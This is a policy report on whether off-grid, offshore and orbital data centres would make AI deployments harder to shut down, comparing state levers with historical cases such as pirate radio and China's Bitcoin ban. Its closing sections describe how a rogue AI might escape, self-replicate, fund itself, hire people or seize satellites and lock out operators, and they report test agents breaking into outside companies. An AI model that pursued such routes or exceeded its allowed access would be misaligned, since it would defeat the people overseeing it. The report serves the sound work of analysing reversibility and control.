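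### What the home state can add

For a site on land, the government of the country where it is located has the most ways to stop it. If the operator refuses to shut down, the government can cut off gas to a site that runs on turbines, or send police to disconnect one that runs on solar panels and batteries. Either would take only days in most countries.

To shut down a data centre at sea, the home state might have to send a ship. A seabed data centre powered from shore is easy to switch off from land, but a wave-powered float in the middle of the Pacific could be a week's sailing from the nearest coastguard vessel. The state could first try to have the float's satellite link cut, which the company providing it could do in minutes. The float would go on computing, but it couldn't send anyone the results.

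To stop a model running in orbit, the home state depends almost entirely on the company and its staff. The US government could order SpaceX to shut the model down, though it might first need clearer legal authority, and it could threaten the company's licences, contracts and executives. If SpaceX still refused, the government could take over the control centre, but it would need engineers who knew the system and had the right credentials. A court order addressed to those engineers personally might work better than one addressed to the company, because they would have to send the command.

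A launch ban would immediately stop a constellation from growing but would do little to the satellites already in orbit. SpaceX would be quite vulnerable to a ban because it needs launch approval for every replacement satellite. A ban on chip sales would work slowly, and in much the same way on land, in orbit and at sea.

The United States also depends on SpaceX, which makes government threats against the company less convincing. SpaceX had about $22 billion in federal contracts in 2025, according to Reuters. During a public quarrel with Trump that year, Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. He withdrew the threat, but NASA's lawyers had felt they needed to work out whether it counted as notice to end the contract. A government that relies on one company for astronaut transport, military communications and AI would think hard before seizing that company's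 control centre.

### Nearby customers are harder to cut off

A data centre that sells answers around the world needs long-distance cables or satellites, and governments can give orders to the companies that run them. One that serves people nearby may need neither. If someone cut Cordova, Alaska, off from the outside world, the town's hydropowered data centre could still reach the local utility and businesses over local wires, provided it stored the model and its software on site. A government would have to send someone to Cordova to cut those wires, which would be easy for the US government but not for a foreign one. A mine or a military base with its own server would be equally hard to cut off from abroad.

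A satellite's customers are all hundreds of kilometres away or more. Starmind's traffic would come down through Starlink to authorised earth stations, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Most of it would presumably go through large gateways connected to the internet by fibre, but some could go straight to a customer's dish.

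A state could close the gateways on its territory within days. SpaceX could then route the traffic by laser to a gateway in another country, so cutting off the whole constellation would take either many states acting together or the US government alone. The chips would then keep running on solar power, but nobody on the ground could use them.

Satellite links also make sites on Earth harder to cut off. Starlink dishes kept the scam compounds online after Thailand disconnected them, and an AI site could use the same backup. By the earlier estimates, a 10-megawatt site would send about 250 megabits of text a second, which a modest number of dishes could probably carry. The government would then need help from both the satellite company and the cable company to cut the site off.

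Jamming, or drowning out a signal with radio noise, doesn't require anyone's cooperation. Russia jammed Starlink in Ukraine in 2022, but SpaceX largely solved the problem with software updates that made the signal hop between frequencies. Iranian jamming in 2026 was more sophisticated and did more lasting damage to the service. But a jammer affects only the area around it, and the laser links between satellites would keep working.

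### What a rival great power could do

A rival government can't give orders to the operator, and it can withhold only what it supplies. The United States can restrict sales of advanced chips to China, for example, but China can't stop SpaceX from launching satellites. A fuel embargo would work only against a site that imports its fuel, so it wouldn't stop an off-grid site beside an American gas field.

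Quicker methods are hostile acts, such as cyberattacks, secret sabotage of equipment and open attack. Drones have already attacked data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the conflict between Iran, the United States and Israel, according to the Lowy Institute. An off-grid site is as exposed to attack as any other large building, and its power plant is an additional target. Solar panels spread over several square kilometres would be harder to destroy than a few turbines, but the chips would still be in one place.

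Sites at sea are probably the easiest for a rival to attack quietly. A float in the open ocean may have no crew, and nobody nearby would see who towed it away or sank it. Seizing a foreign vessel on the high seas would usually be illegal, but the owner might struggle to prove who did it. An attack on an unmanned float would kill nobody and create no lasting debris, so the attacker might expect a milder response than for bombing a data centre in Texas.

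### Would it be practical to shoot down a constellation?

Forethought estimates that an anti-satellite interceptor costs tens of millions of dollars, while replacing a satellite costs a few million. Chips make a computing satellite more expensive than most, but it would still cost less than an interceptor. At the cost per gigawatt in Forethought's cautious case, a Starmind satellite would cost about $6 million, more than half of it for chips and servers.

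If each interceptor cost $20 million and never missed, destroying 1,000 satellites would cost $20 billion and remove 120 megawatts of computing, about a ninth of the capacity of the New Carlisle data centre in Indiana. Replacing the satellites would cost about $6 billion and take 27 Starship flights carrying 37 satellites each, or about ten weeks at the launch rate US regulators now allow. If SpaceX had already launched the 100,000 satellites its licence requires by 2035, it would lose only 1 percent of them.

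A large constellation therefore favours the defender, because each interceptor destroys far less computing than a single missile could disable at a large data centre on land. The defender doesn't have this advantage yet, since an attacker could afford to shoot down the first few dozen satellites. The advantage also depends on SpaceX launching replacements. A rival could prevent that by damaging the company's few launch sites and factories, though the existing satellites would keep running.

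Debris makes shooting down satellites even less attractive. The Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from American, Russian, Chinese and Indian anti-satellite tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. A small number of tests produced that debris, so destroying 1,000 satellites might create hundreds of times as much. At the heights where SpaceX wants to put most of Starmind, some of it would stay in orbit for centuries. The Lowy Institute warns that weather forecasting, navigation and disaster response could suffer for years, even in countries that took no part in the conflict. The United States said in 2022 that it would stop testing missiles that destroy satellites, and it has endorsed an international norm against such tests, but talks on a wider agreement have mostly stalled.

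Forethought considers the possibility that a state with few satellites of its own, and so less to lose, could threaten to fill an orbit with debris and disable many data centres at once. Having more satellites would not protect against this and might make it worse, because each collision would create fragments that could hit others. A nuclear explosion in orbit could also disable many satellites together, but it would damage those of every country and probably bring severe retaliation. These threats might be useful to a government that was already desperate, but they are not a sensible way to withdraw an AI model.

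China, Russia and the United States are also developing spacecraft that can approach and disable a satellite, possibly without creating debris. CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026) describes increasingly sophisticated Chinese manoeuvres of this kind, but in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where satellites are few and expensive. Disabling a constellation this way would take a very large fleet.

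*How the U.S., Russia, and China Aim to Fight the First Space War* argues instead that space favours the attacker and rewards whoever strikes first, partly because satellites are fragile. This is convincing for a navy that depends on a few large satellites, but less so for a constellation whose satellites can each work alone, unless the attacker is willing to make the whole orbit unusable.

### States with no space programme

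For a state without rockets or satellites, an orbital data centre is much like one in a foreign country, because the state can't enter either. It can still forbid local companies from buying the service, block payments, and order network companies to stop carrying the traffic. But customers of an orbital data centre may have satellite dishes, which the police have to find one at a time.

Sharma argues in JURIST that emerging economies excluded from the governance of orbital computing will become dependent on those who own it. The Starlink cases partly support him. Thailand could disconnect what it supplied to the scam compounds, but it needed SpaceX to cut off Starlink. Ukraine's 2026 cut-off also depended on SpaceX's willingness to help. But many countries already depend on foreign companies for AI that runs on the ground, so moving it to orbit would make an existing dependency harder to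 escape. A country that wanted to be able to stop its own AI services would do better to host them at home, where its police could reach them.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage could limit AI without anyone having to carry it out. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the theory that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed.

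Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if a state seemed close to building AI far more capable than people, its rivals would fear that it would use the AI to dominate them or would lose control of it. The rivals would therefore try to disable the project before it succeeded, with means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. A government that expected this would have good reason not to start such a project. The three think major powers are already in roughly this position, and they recommend several ways to keep it stable, including putting data centres in remote places so that an attack on one wouldn't harm a city.

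For this threat to work, rivals have to notice the project in time and be able to disable it, and the state has to believe that they would. Moving off the grid doesn't make a large project harder to notice. It may make the threat more believable, because an attack on an isolated gas plant would affect little besides the data centre, while an attack on a grid-connected data centre's power supply could black out homes and hospitals.

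Spreading a training run across many sites is more of a problem for the theory. Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run used 23 sites, so a rival that disabled one would remove only about 4 percent of the computing power. With ordinary training, the developer would then have to restart from a saved copy without that site, but with Google's Decoupled DiLoCo the other sites could keep training. A rival might have to attack most of the sites to stop the project, which would look much more like starting a war than sabotaging a single building would. A cyberattack on software that all the sites shared could still stop them all at once.

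Orbit would make little difference at first, because the theory is mainly about training and the first orbital data centres will mostly run models that are already trained. If frontier training did move to orbit, rivals could easily see the satellites but would struggle to destroy enough of them. Sabotage by staff would become harder after launch, since nobody would work near the machines. Rivals' main remaining options would be cyberattacks through the ground systems and tampering with hardware before launch.

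The theory has weaknesses even for ordinary data centres. There is no clear moment when an AI project becomes dangerous, as there is when a nuclear missile is launched, and much of the progress comes from better algorithms, which don't show up in satellite images. Rivals might therefore attack a project that was never a threat, or attack too late. Sabotage may only cause a delay, because a developer that has kept a copy of the weights can start again elsewhere. A nuclear power might also retaliate for an attack on its data centres instead of giving up. The threat of attack becomes less effective over time, because it encourages states to disperse and hide their computing.

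Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could reply that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone approves of it, so it's better to make the threat explicit and agree on its limits. That's fair, but it means the theory describes a danger at least as much as it offers a policy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States become resilient enough to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than try to restrict the pace of AI progress.

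### If nobody controls the AI

All of this assumes that a company or a government controls the system. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, considers an AI that has escaped human control, spread around the world and become an imminent threat to humanity. The paper examines three options the United States might have for acting on its own at short notice: using the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions to damage electronics, shutting down the internet, or releasing other AI programs to hunt the rogue one.

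Vermeer concludes that none of them is likely to be reliable. The pulse might not damage enough computers, and it would wreck infrastructure that people need and could look like the start of a nuclear war. The internet has too many redundant routes to shut down completely, and trying would disrupt essential services. AI programs built to hunt down a rogue AI are still speculative and might themselves get out of control. He recommends that governments plan and coordinate before a crisis, and gives priority to preventing a rogue AI from spreading.

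A government would also have to know what it was fighting. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who or what was behind the attack, because other countries' responses would depend on it.

Off-grid and orbital computing would both make the options in Vermeer's paper less effective, though the paper isn't about either. An electromagnetic pulse would do part of its damage by disrupting the power grid, which an off-grid site doesn't need. Satellites that communicate by laser could keep exchanging data while the internet on the ground was down. Vermeer left out cutting power to individual data centres because he was looking for options with global reach. Cutting power would be much better than any of his three options against a rogue AI confined to a few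 known sites. But someone would have to go to an off-grid site to do it, and nobody could go to a satellite to do the same.

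## What happened when states tried to shut down dispersed or offshore systems before?

States have had mixed success against services that operated offshore or from many scattered sites. In 1967 Britain silenced most of its offshore radio stations by punishing people on land who supplied them or advertised on them. Governments did almost nothing to stop HavenCo, which rented out servers on a North Sea platform, but it failed because few customers wanted its service. China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining drove much of the industry abroad, but a good deal survived or came back. Iran has outlawed and jammed Starlink, but people there have still used it.

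These four cases are well known partly because they make good stories. They can show what is possible, but not how often such efforts succeed.

### Pirate radio and the people who supplied it

Radio Caroline began broadcasting pop music from a ship off Essex in March 1964. The ship stayed just outside British territorial waters, which then extended only three miles. The BBC, which had a monopoly on radio, played little pop. The National Archives (2017) cite a Gallup poll that found over 6 million of the 19 million adults within range had listened to Caroline in its first three weeks. The figure comes from a public relations firm's note, so it may be too high, but a survey that autumn found that most people in areas with good reception had heard the station.

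Advertising made offshore radio a substantial business. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) cites estimates that Radio Caroline's southern ship earned £15,000 a week in 1965 and that its rival Radio London earned over £1 million in 1966.

The government first used ordinary broadcasting law against stations on disused wartime forts, some of which turned out to be inside territorial waters. In November 1966 a court fined Roy Bates, who ran Radio Essex from one of these forts, £100. He moved his equipment to another fort farther out. Two more fort stations closed in 1967 after losing in court, but the law didn't apply to foreign ships on the high seas.

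Parliament solved the problem with the *Marine, &c. Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967*, which mostly left the foreign ships alone and went after everyone who kept them running. It became a crime for anyone in Britain, or any British subject at sea, to:

- supply a station with a ship, a transmitter, spare parts, fuel or food
- carry goods or people to it, or hire its crew
- provide records or write material for it, or appear on air
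- advertise on it, or publish its programme times

Offenders faced up to two years in prison. The Act also treated an advertisement as taking place wherever people heard it, so an advertiser couldn't avoid the law just by booking airtime abroad. It made exceptions for rescuing people and treating the sick.

According to Pirate Radio Hall of Fame's *No Man Will Ever Forget Monday August 14th Nineteen Hundred and Sixty-Seven*, there were ten stations around the coast in 1966. By the morning of August 15, 1967, when the Act was in force, only Caroline's two ships were left. Court rulings on territorial waters led to about three of the eight closures, and the Act led to at least four. Radio London had planned to carry on, but it couldn't find enough foreign advertisers, or enough British ones willing to break the law.

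Caroline kept broadcasting for another six and a half months. Its northern ship lay off the Isle of Man, whose parliament opposed the Act, but the British government extended the law to the island. Some foreign presenters stayed, since the ban on taking part in broadcasts from the high seas covered only British subjects. But the advertising ban had removed the station's main income, according to New Histories. The station was in financial trouble when boarding parties took over both ships on March 2 and 3, 1968, and tugs towed them to Amsterdam. One party cut off the southern ship's broadcast in the middle of a record, according to Pirate Radio Hall of Fame.

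The Act wouldn't have stopped foreigners from running a station with supplies and advertising entirely from abroad. British officials worried about this in 1967 because European countries were slow to ratify a treaty against offshore stations. The gap narrowed as more countries passed similar laws. Denmark, Sweden and Belgium had acted before Britain, according to *Broadcasting From The High Seas* (Harris, 1977). Ireland followed in 1968 and the Netherlands in 1974. Even so, Caroline came back and broadcast from ships, on and off, for about two more decades.

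The government also gave listeners a legal alternative. The BBC launched Radio 1, a pop station, on September 30, 1967, and hired several of the pirates' presenters. Any new pirate station would have had to compete with it, so it is hard to say how much of the lasting success came from the Act itself.

### HavenCo, the data haven that few people wanted

Bates moved to Roughs Tower, a fort seven miles off the English coast, and in September 1967 declared it the independent Principality of Sealand. The government had offered him £5,000 to leave, but he asked for £90,000, and it was unwilling to send marines against a family. In 1968 a British court acquitted him of firearms charges because the fort was outside territorial waters. Britain extended its waters to 12 miles in 1987 and has claimed jurisdiction over Sealand ever since, but it has never enforced the claim.

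HavenCo moved servers onto the platform in 2000. Its American founders, including Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, wanted to host data that other countries restricted, out of reach of any court. Lackey told *Wired* that within ten years the company would no doubt have servers "on ships, on the moon, and on orbiting satellites." The founders thought revenue might reach $65 million by the end of the third year.

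HavenCo ended up with about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. It had said it would fill its server room with nitrogen to keep intruders out, but it never did, and the room was mostly empty. Its fibre link to England arrived late, and the company providing service over it then went bankrupt, causing a two-month outage. The backup satellite link carried only 128 kilobits a second. Lackey estimated that hosting there cost ten times as much as on land.

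Grimmelmann gives several reasons why demand never appeared. A company that moved its emails to Sealand still had offices and managers elsewhere, and a court could jail the managers until they produced the emails. Gambling sites needed to take payments, so they set up companies in their customers' countries and usually rented servers there too. Other customers didn't need a haven. The Tibetan government in exile, the only client HavenCo publicly confirmed, later used an ordinary hosting company in Arkansas. Criminals could rent servers with stolen credit cards, and people sharing films or music illegally could use their own computers.

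HavenCo also had no protection from its host. In 2002 a businessman proposed streaming films from the platform without the studios' permission, and the Bates family refused, fearing the United States would press Britain to act. That November, Lackey agreed to hand over control in return for repayment of HavenCo's debts. He says Sealand broke the agreement within days, shut him out and still owed him $220,000. Michael Bates, Roy's son, disputes this and says he put a lot of his own time into the company for almost no return. Sealand had no independent court to settle the dispute. HavenCo's website went offline in 2008.

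Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed because it had too little law, not too much. This explains the company's dispute with the Bates family well, but his evidence suggests it was already in trouble by then, with ten customers and very high costs. Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, two legal scholars he discusses, emphasise governments' power over banks and other intermediaries. HavenCo is better evidence for their view that an offshore computer doesn't help much if the business using it stays on land. It is weak evidence on whether a government could have shut down a haven that people badly wanted, because no government seriously tried.

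### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to solve puzzles, and the Bitcoin network pays the winners in new coins. In May 2021 China's central government called for a crackdown on mining. Provincial authorities then ordered mines to close and told electricity companies to cut their power. In June, Sichuan listed 26 suspected mines for disconnection. In September the central government banned new mining projects and told local authorities to phase out existing ones.

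The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a University of Cambridge research centre, estimates that China's share of Bitcoin mining was about 76 percent in September 2019 and had already fallen to 46 percent by April 2021. The estimated share dropped to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22 percent in September and was 21 percent in January 2022.

Neither the reported fall to zero nor the sudden return is very believable. The centre gets its data from a few mining pools (groups of miners who share their earnings) that represent less than half of world mining. The pools locate miners by internet address, which a miner can disguise by connecting through another country. The centre suspected that many Chinese miners had kept mining behind foreign addresses during the worst of the crackdown, then became less careful about hiding.

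The computing power of the whole Bitcoin network is a useful check because it can be estimated from how fast the puzzles are solved, wherever the miners are. It fell by about half between May and early July 2021. If China had 46 percent of the world's mining, nearly all of it must have stopped for a while. If China's true share was higher because some miners had disguised their location before the ban, some could have kept going throughout. Either way, the ban shut down a large amount of computing in about two months.

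Much of that computing started again elsewhere. The US share of mining rose from 17 percent in April 2021 to 38 percent in January 2022, and the network regained its former computing power by the end of 2021. Some of this capacity came from new equipment, but many Chinese miners had shipped their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and other countries.

Miners who stayed in China made themselves harder to find. The Cambridge researchers named off-grid electricity and small, scattered operations as two of the main ways of evading the ban. One miner told CNBC in late 2021 that he had spread his machines over several sites and drew power from small local sources, such as dams, that weren't connected to the main grid. The electricity companies therefore couldn't see how much he was using.

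Later reporting suggests that mining in China has recovered further. In November 2025, Reuters reported that the data site Hashrate Index put China's share of world mining at 14 percent, the third largest, and that the research firm CryptoQuant put it at 15 to 20 percent. Miners were using cheap electricity in places such as Xinjiang that produce more than they can send elsewhere. The recovery probably reflects weaker enforcement as well as better hiding, since officials in a region with surplus power have little reason to look for people who buy it.

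China's share of the network fell from 46 percent to 14 percent, but the whole network had grown about sixfold since April 2021, so China had nearly twice as much computing as before the ban. Newer machines do far more work with the same electricity, so Chinese miners may not have been using any more power. A government trying to cap AI computing would likewise miss growth that came from more efficient machines if it measured only electricity.

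### Starlink in Iran

Iran has never licensed Starlink, but SpaceX made the service available there during the protests of 2022, and people began smuggling in terminals. Iran complained to the International Telecommunication Union, whose Radio Regulations Board sided with Iran in 2023 and 2024. The Board held that a satellite service needs the permission of the country where people use it, and asked the United States and Norway, which had filed for Starlink's frequencies, to have the terminals in Iran disabled.

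Starlink terminals in Iran kept working. SpaceX could presumably have turned them off, as it has in Ukraine and Myanmar, but the International Telecommunication Union couldn't force it to. The United States also did not want to help Iran censor the internet.

Iran therefore had to act against users. Under a 2025 law, people who used Starlink faced up to two years in prison, and dealers faced more. Even so, activists estimated that the country had about 50,000 terminals by January 2026, or only about one for every 1,800 people, although neighbours often share a connection.

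That month, Iran shut down almost all internet access during mass protests and jammed Starlink at the same time. Amir Rashidi of the Miaan Group, a digital rights organisation, reported that terminals were losing about 30 percent of their data packets, and as much as 80 percent in some areas. Police also searched for dishes on roofs. Some people still sent out videos of the crackdown.

These figures are rough because they come from activists who had limited access to the country during a blackout. They are consistent with jamming that seriously degraded the service in some neighbourhoods without ending it everywhere. Shutting down the ordinary internet was more effective against most Iranians, because they had no terminal.

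### Would the same levers work on AI?

| Case | Main lever | Effect | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate radio | Ban on supplies, staff and advertising | Ten stations in 1966, two by August 15, 1967, and neither on air after March 3, 1968 | Caroline, which later returned |
| HavenCo | No serious government action | About ten customers; website offline in 2008 | Sealand itself |
| Bitcoin mining in China | Electricity cut-offs | World mining fell by about half in two months | Hidden mines in China, and machines moved abroad |
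| Starlink in Iran | Arrests and jamming | Packet losses of 30 to 80 percent in January 2026 | Part of the service |

These outcomes differed in large part because pirate stations had customers and Bitcoin miners did not. The stations needed advertisers, who had shops and offices in Britain and so could be punished for buying airtime. Miners earn their income from the Bitcoin network itself, so China had no customers to target with a similar ban. A company selling AI answers from orbit would be more like Radio London, since governments could punish the businesses that bought from it. They would not have that option against a company or army that ran AI only for its own purposes.

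The Act of 1967 also worked because ships need constant supplies. Early that year Bates left four men on Roughs Tower with three days' food, and a lifeboat had to rescue them after 17 days. A satellite needs no such deliveries, so a similar ban would work far more slowly against an orbital data centre.

AI chips are easier for governments to restrict than mining machines were. China banned mining but let its companies keep making most of the world's mining machines, and one of them, Canaan, earned about 30 percent of its revenue in China in 2024. A government that wanted to limit AI could control chip sales as well as electricity. At Forethought's prices, the computing equipment for a 10-megawatt site would also cost about $256 million, so its owner would risk losing much more than someone with a shed full of mining machines.

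Bitcoin mining is a reasonable guide to inference but a poor one to training a leading model. The Bitcoin network can keep running if half its miners disappear for a month, but a similar loss would badly disrupt most training runs. Inference needs so little bandwidth that even HavenCo's 128-kilobit backup link could carry nearly half the text that an eight-chip server produces.

HavenCo's experience also suggests that many people who want a banned model won't bother with an orbital haven. File sharing made a data haven unnecessary for most copyright infringement because people could use their own computers. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can likewise run it on a server at home or at work if they can get the chips. Large commercial services have more reason to consider orbit, but they also have the most to lose on the ground.

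The biggest difference may be how much states want AI. No major power wanted to protect the pirate stations, and China's leaders were willing to lose an industry they considered wasteful. Starlink survived in Iran partly because the United States supported it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that the US government had secretly sent in thousands of terminals. The US government has also gone to court to keep xAI's turbines running in Mississippi. If a government regards an AI system as vital to its security, other countries can't expect it to pass a law like the 1967 Act against that system.

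The Act came more than three years after Caroline's first broadcast, and the station's ships lasted another six months. That delay did little harm when the problem was unlicensed pop music, but a government trying to withdraw a dangerous AI model would need the law in place beforehand. Even then, a ban on suppliers and customers might take months to stop an operator with savings.

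## Would dispersed computing make AI deployment harder to undo?

Leaving the public grid makes an AI deployment only slightly harder to undo. Moving it into orbit could make it much harder if the operator refuses to cooperate, because satellites can keep computing for years without fuel, repairs or visits. But very few companies, perhaps only SpaceX, would control those satellites, so a shutdown could be quick if they agreed. Deployment is also hard to undo because people and governments come to depend on AI services, and because nobody can recall weights that a developer has already published. These two obstacles are at least as serious and have little to do with where the chips are.

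### What a withdrawal needs

Practical reversibility means that someone could in fact withdraw a deployment. Withdrawal requires a technical means of stopping the system, someone with the authority to use it, enough time to act, and society's willingness to accept the consequences.

Each part has been missing in at least one of the cases so far. Iran had authority over its own territory but no means of switching off Starlink. The FCC can put a lot of pressure on SpaceX, but it probably has no authority over the models that Starmind satellites run. The FCC did have authority over Swarm's unauthorised satellites, but took 11 months to reach a settlement. Mississippi could have acted against xAI's turbines from the start, but it wanted the data centre.

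How long a government can wait to undo a deployment depends on the danger. It could wait months for the operator to replace a model that gives bad tax advice, but a week might be too long if the model were helping people break into hospital computers. A ban on launches or chip sales takes years to have much effect, so it can't deal with an urgent danger, but it could still shrink a deployment that a country had gradually decided it didn't want.

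The longer officials argue about who has the authority to withdraw a service, the more customers build their work around it, and the harder it becomes to withdraw.

### How long would abandoned hardware keep working?

The table estimates what one Starmind satellite would have left if SpaceX stopped launching satellites and nobody told the existing ones to shut down. It counts the satellite's computers as 95 H100s and uses the lower and higher failure rates from Meta's cluster on Earth (9 and 17 percent a year) and Forethought's 8 percent yearly loss of solar output.

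| Years without support | H100s working, at 9% a year | H100s working, at 17% a year | Solar power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 95 | 250 kW |
| 1 | 86 | 79 | 230 kW |
| 5 | 59 | 37 | 165 kW |
| 10 | 37 | 15 | 109 kW |
| 15 | 23 | 6 | 72 kW |

At the lower rate, 62 percent of the chips remain after five years and 39 percent after ten. The 37 H100s left on each satellite by then, with their equipment, would need only about 47 kilowatts, so power wouldn't be the limit. If SpaceX had launched the 100,000 satellites its licence requires by 2035, the surviving chips would draw 4.7 gigawatts a decade later, more than four times as much as the computing equipment at New Carlisle.

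A satellite would also lose most of its capacity to serve customers long before it lost the ability to run a good model. Kimi K3 fits in the memory of 18 H100s at half a byte per parameter. A satellite that started with 95 H100s would still have 18 working after 17 years at the lower failure rate, or after nearly nine years at the higher one. Waiting for the chips to fail would therefore be a very slow way to withdraw a particular model.

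Other parts would probably fail sooner. Forethought notes that Starlink's thrusters are rated for five years. Once the thrusters fail or run out of propellant, a satellite can't dodge other objects, which each Starlink satellite now does 35 to 40 times a year. It also needs working reaction wheels, which spin to turn it toward the Sun. Pointing problems cause about a fifth of all spacecraft failures, although commercial wheels are rated for at least 15 years. A satellite in an orbit with regular darkness also depends on batteries. At the higher altitudes SpaceX wants, a satellite would lose chips to radiation faster than the rate used in the table. Five to ten years of useful computing seems a reasonable guess for a satellite without support, but no one has tested it.

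A dead satellite near 500 kilometres falls back to Earth within years, but one near 1,000 kilometres can stay up for centuries or longer. Solar storms can bring satellites down sooner by heating the upper atmosphere, which expands and slows them. In February 2022, a moderate storm brought down 38 of 49 newly launched Starlink satellites that were at only 210 kilometres. Those at their normal height of 550 kilometres compensated for the extra drag with their thrusters, which an abandoned satellite might no longer be able to use.

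A government could completely withdraw an AI model from satellites and still leave a debris problem that lasts for decades, because dead satellites remain a hazard to other spacecraft. *Орбита не резиновая* reports that SpaceX told the FCC its light, flexible solar panels should produce little debris in a collision, and that the greater danger comes from dense parts such as electronics, batteries and engines. The computers are among those dense parts. If satellites broke up at an altitude of 500 to 600 kilometres, there would be no practical way to remove the fragments, and some would take decades to fall (*The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*).

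A satellite with working chips can provide service only if people can reach it. Starmind's traffic would pass through Starlink satellites, which also last about five years. If all launches stopped, both the network and the number of working computers would shrink. A backup radio might keep some satellites reachable, but only through someone with the right ground equipment and passwords.

On land, an abandoned gas-powered site would stop when its fuel ran out. One with solar panels and batteries could last longer, but its pumps, fans and network switches need maintenance. A 100-megawatt site would have about 12,000 hardware failures in its first year, while a single server with eight H100s would have one every nine months on average, and a restart might fix it. Small sites are therefore the most likely to run unattended for long periods, although anyone who finds one can unplug it.

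### Could an AI system keep itself running?

An abandoned data centre would be more worrying if the AI on it could look after itself. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) gave an early definition of part of this ability, which it called "autonomous replication and adaptation". To qualify, a model must be able to make money, use money or other resources to get more computing power, install its own weights on new systems, and improve itself.

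The definition leaves out escape from the developer because the researchers wanted a way to limit the risk even when a model's weights had leaked or been stolen, in which case the model wouldn't need to escape. They warned that the risks become much harder to bound if a system can spread large numbers of copies outside human control.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, later built a set of tests called RepliBench. It divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, copying weights from where they are stored, installing copies on other computers, and keeping those copies running for a long time. Across 86 tasks, the five leading models of the time did not pose a credible threat of self-replication. They could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread themselves, and steal weights protected by simple security, but they struggled to pass the identity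 checks that some companies require of new customers.

Failure on these tests is more informative than success. UK AISI reasons that a model that fails the component tasks probably can't replicate itself, but it doesn't claim that one that passes them all could combine them. It also used simulated payment companies and cloud providers where possible, and real ones might be harder to fool.

Results from the third quarter of 2025 showed improvement in several abilities. UK AISI stressed that the improvement was only in controlled, simplified environments, while Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described "fast increases" in self-replication capabilities. Both descriptions may be accurate. The tested models are now more than a year old, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

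Incidents in 2026 showed that AI agents can break into real outside systems. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Breaking in is one way for an agent to obtain computing power without paying for it, but keeping that power after the owner notices, or earning enough money to replace it, takes different skills. The week's delay also shows that detection can use up much of the time available for a shutdown.

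*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a persistent AI system that acquires and spends its own resources, acts through digital interfaces and operates without human involvement. Such an agent becomes self-funding once its expected revenue covers the cost of inference, storage and outside software services.

That might not take much money. Using Forethought's cost figure for a grid-connected data centre, an eight-chip server costs about $75,000 a year including the hardware, or roughly $200 a day. By the earlier estimate it can run 300 agents at once, so each would have to earn about 70 cents a day to cover the cost. A rented server would cost more, because its owner wants a profit. If agents can do paid work reliably, the harder problem may be finding someone who will pay an unidentified seller and someone who will rent it a server.

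These studies test only what an AI can do through a network connection, not whether it could replace a broken power supply, build a chip or launch a rocket. Nobody has publicly demonstrated an AI system keeping a data centre running for years without people. A self-funding agent on a rented server still relies on the cloud company's technicians, who would keep replacing parts without knowing which program was paying for the server.

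An AI with money could hire people for physical work in the same way, perhaps through a front company. That would be its most plausible way to survive for long on land. But a government could then order banks, landlords and repair firms to stop dealing with it, under the kind of law Britain used against pirate radio.

If such an AI somehow took over a group of satellites, it would have several years of free electricity and pay no rent. But it couldn't replace a failed chip or add a new one without a launch, and few companies sell launches. It would also have to keep the satellites' operator locked out the whole time. Orbit would therefore be better suited to an AI that only needed to last a few years than to one that needed to grow.

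### Who would resist a shutdown?

A deployment might also be hard to undo simply because people want to keep it. By the earlier estimates, a single 100-megawatt site could answer everyday questions for 300 million people. They would lose the service if the site were shut down, whether it was in Texas or in orbit.

How much they would lose depends on what they could use instead. Russian troops who lost Starlink in February 2026, for example, still had radios and fibre-optic cables. Similarly, withdrawing one AI model does fairly little harm if customers can switch to another of similar quality. The same chips could run both, and several companies currently offer models that are close in ability. Withdrawing every model above some level of capability, or switching off a whole constellation, would do far more harm because there would be no good substitute.

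Businesses that have reorganised around AI would find it harder to stop using it. A company that had replaced its call-centre staff with AI agents couldn't rehire and train people in a week. Its remaining employees might oppose a shutdown as strongly as its owners, since their jobs would depend on a service that no longer worked without AI. This would be equally true if the AI ran in a data centre on the ground.

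Armed forces would probably be the hardest users to persuade to switch a system off. A government has more authority over a system its own army uses than over almost any other, but less desire to shut it down, especially during a war. The US Justice Department has already cited national security in defending xAI's data centre in court, though the dispute was only about air pollution. If an army ran a model on satellites because they kept working when ground sites came under attack, the same resilience would make the model hard to shut down.

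Investors would also resist withdrawing orbital computing. SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June 2026. In *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, Tokos (2026) argues that orbital data centres were central to the growth the company promised, even though nobody had shown that they would work at scale. She worries that the promise alone increases SpaceX's market power and makes it harder for others to compete. If orbital data centres were that central, investors would have a financial stake in them before many had been built.

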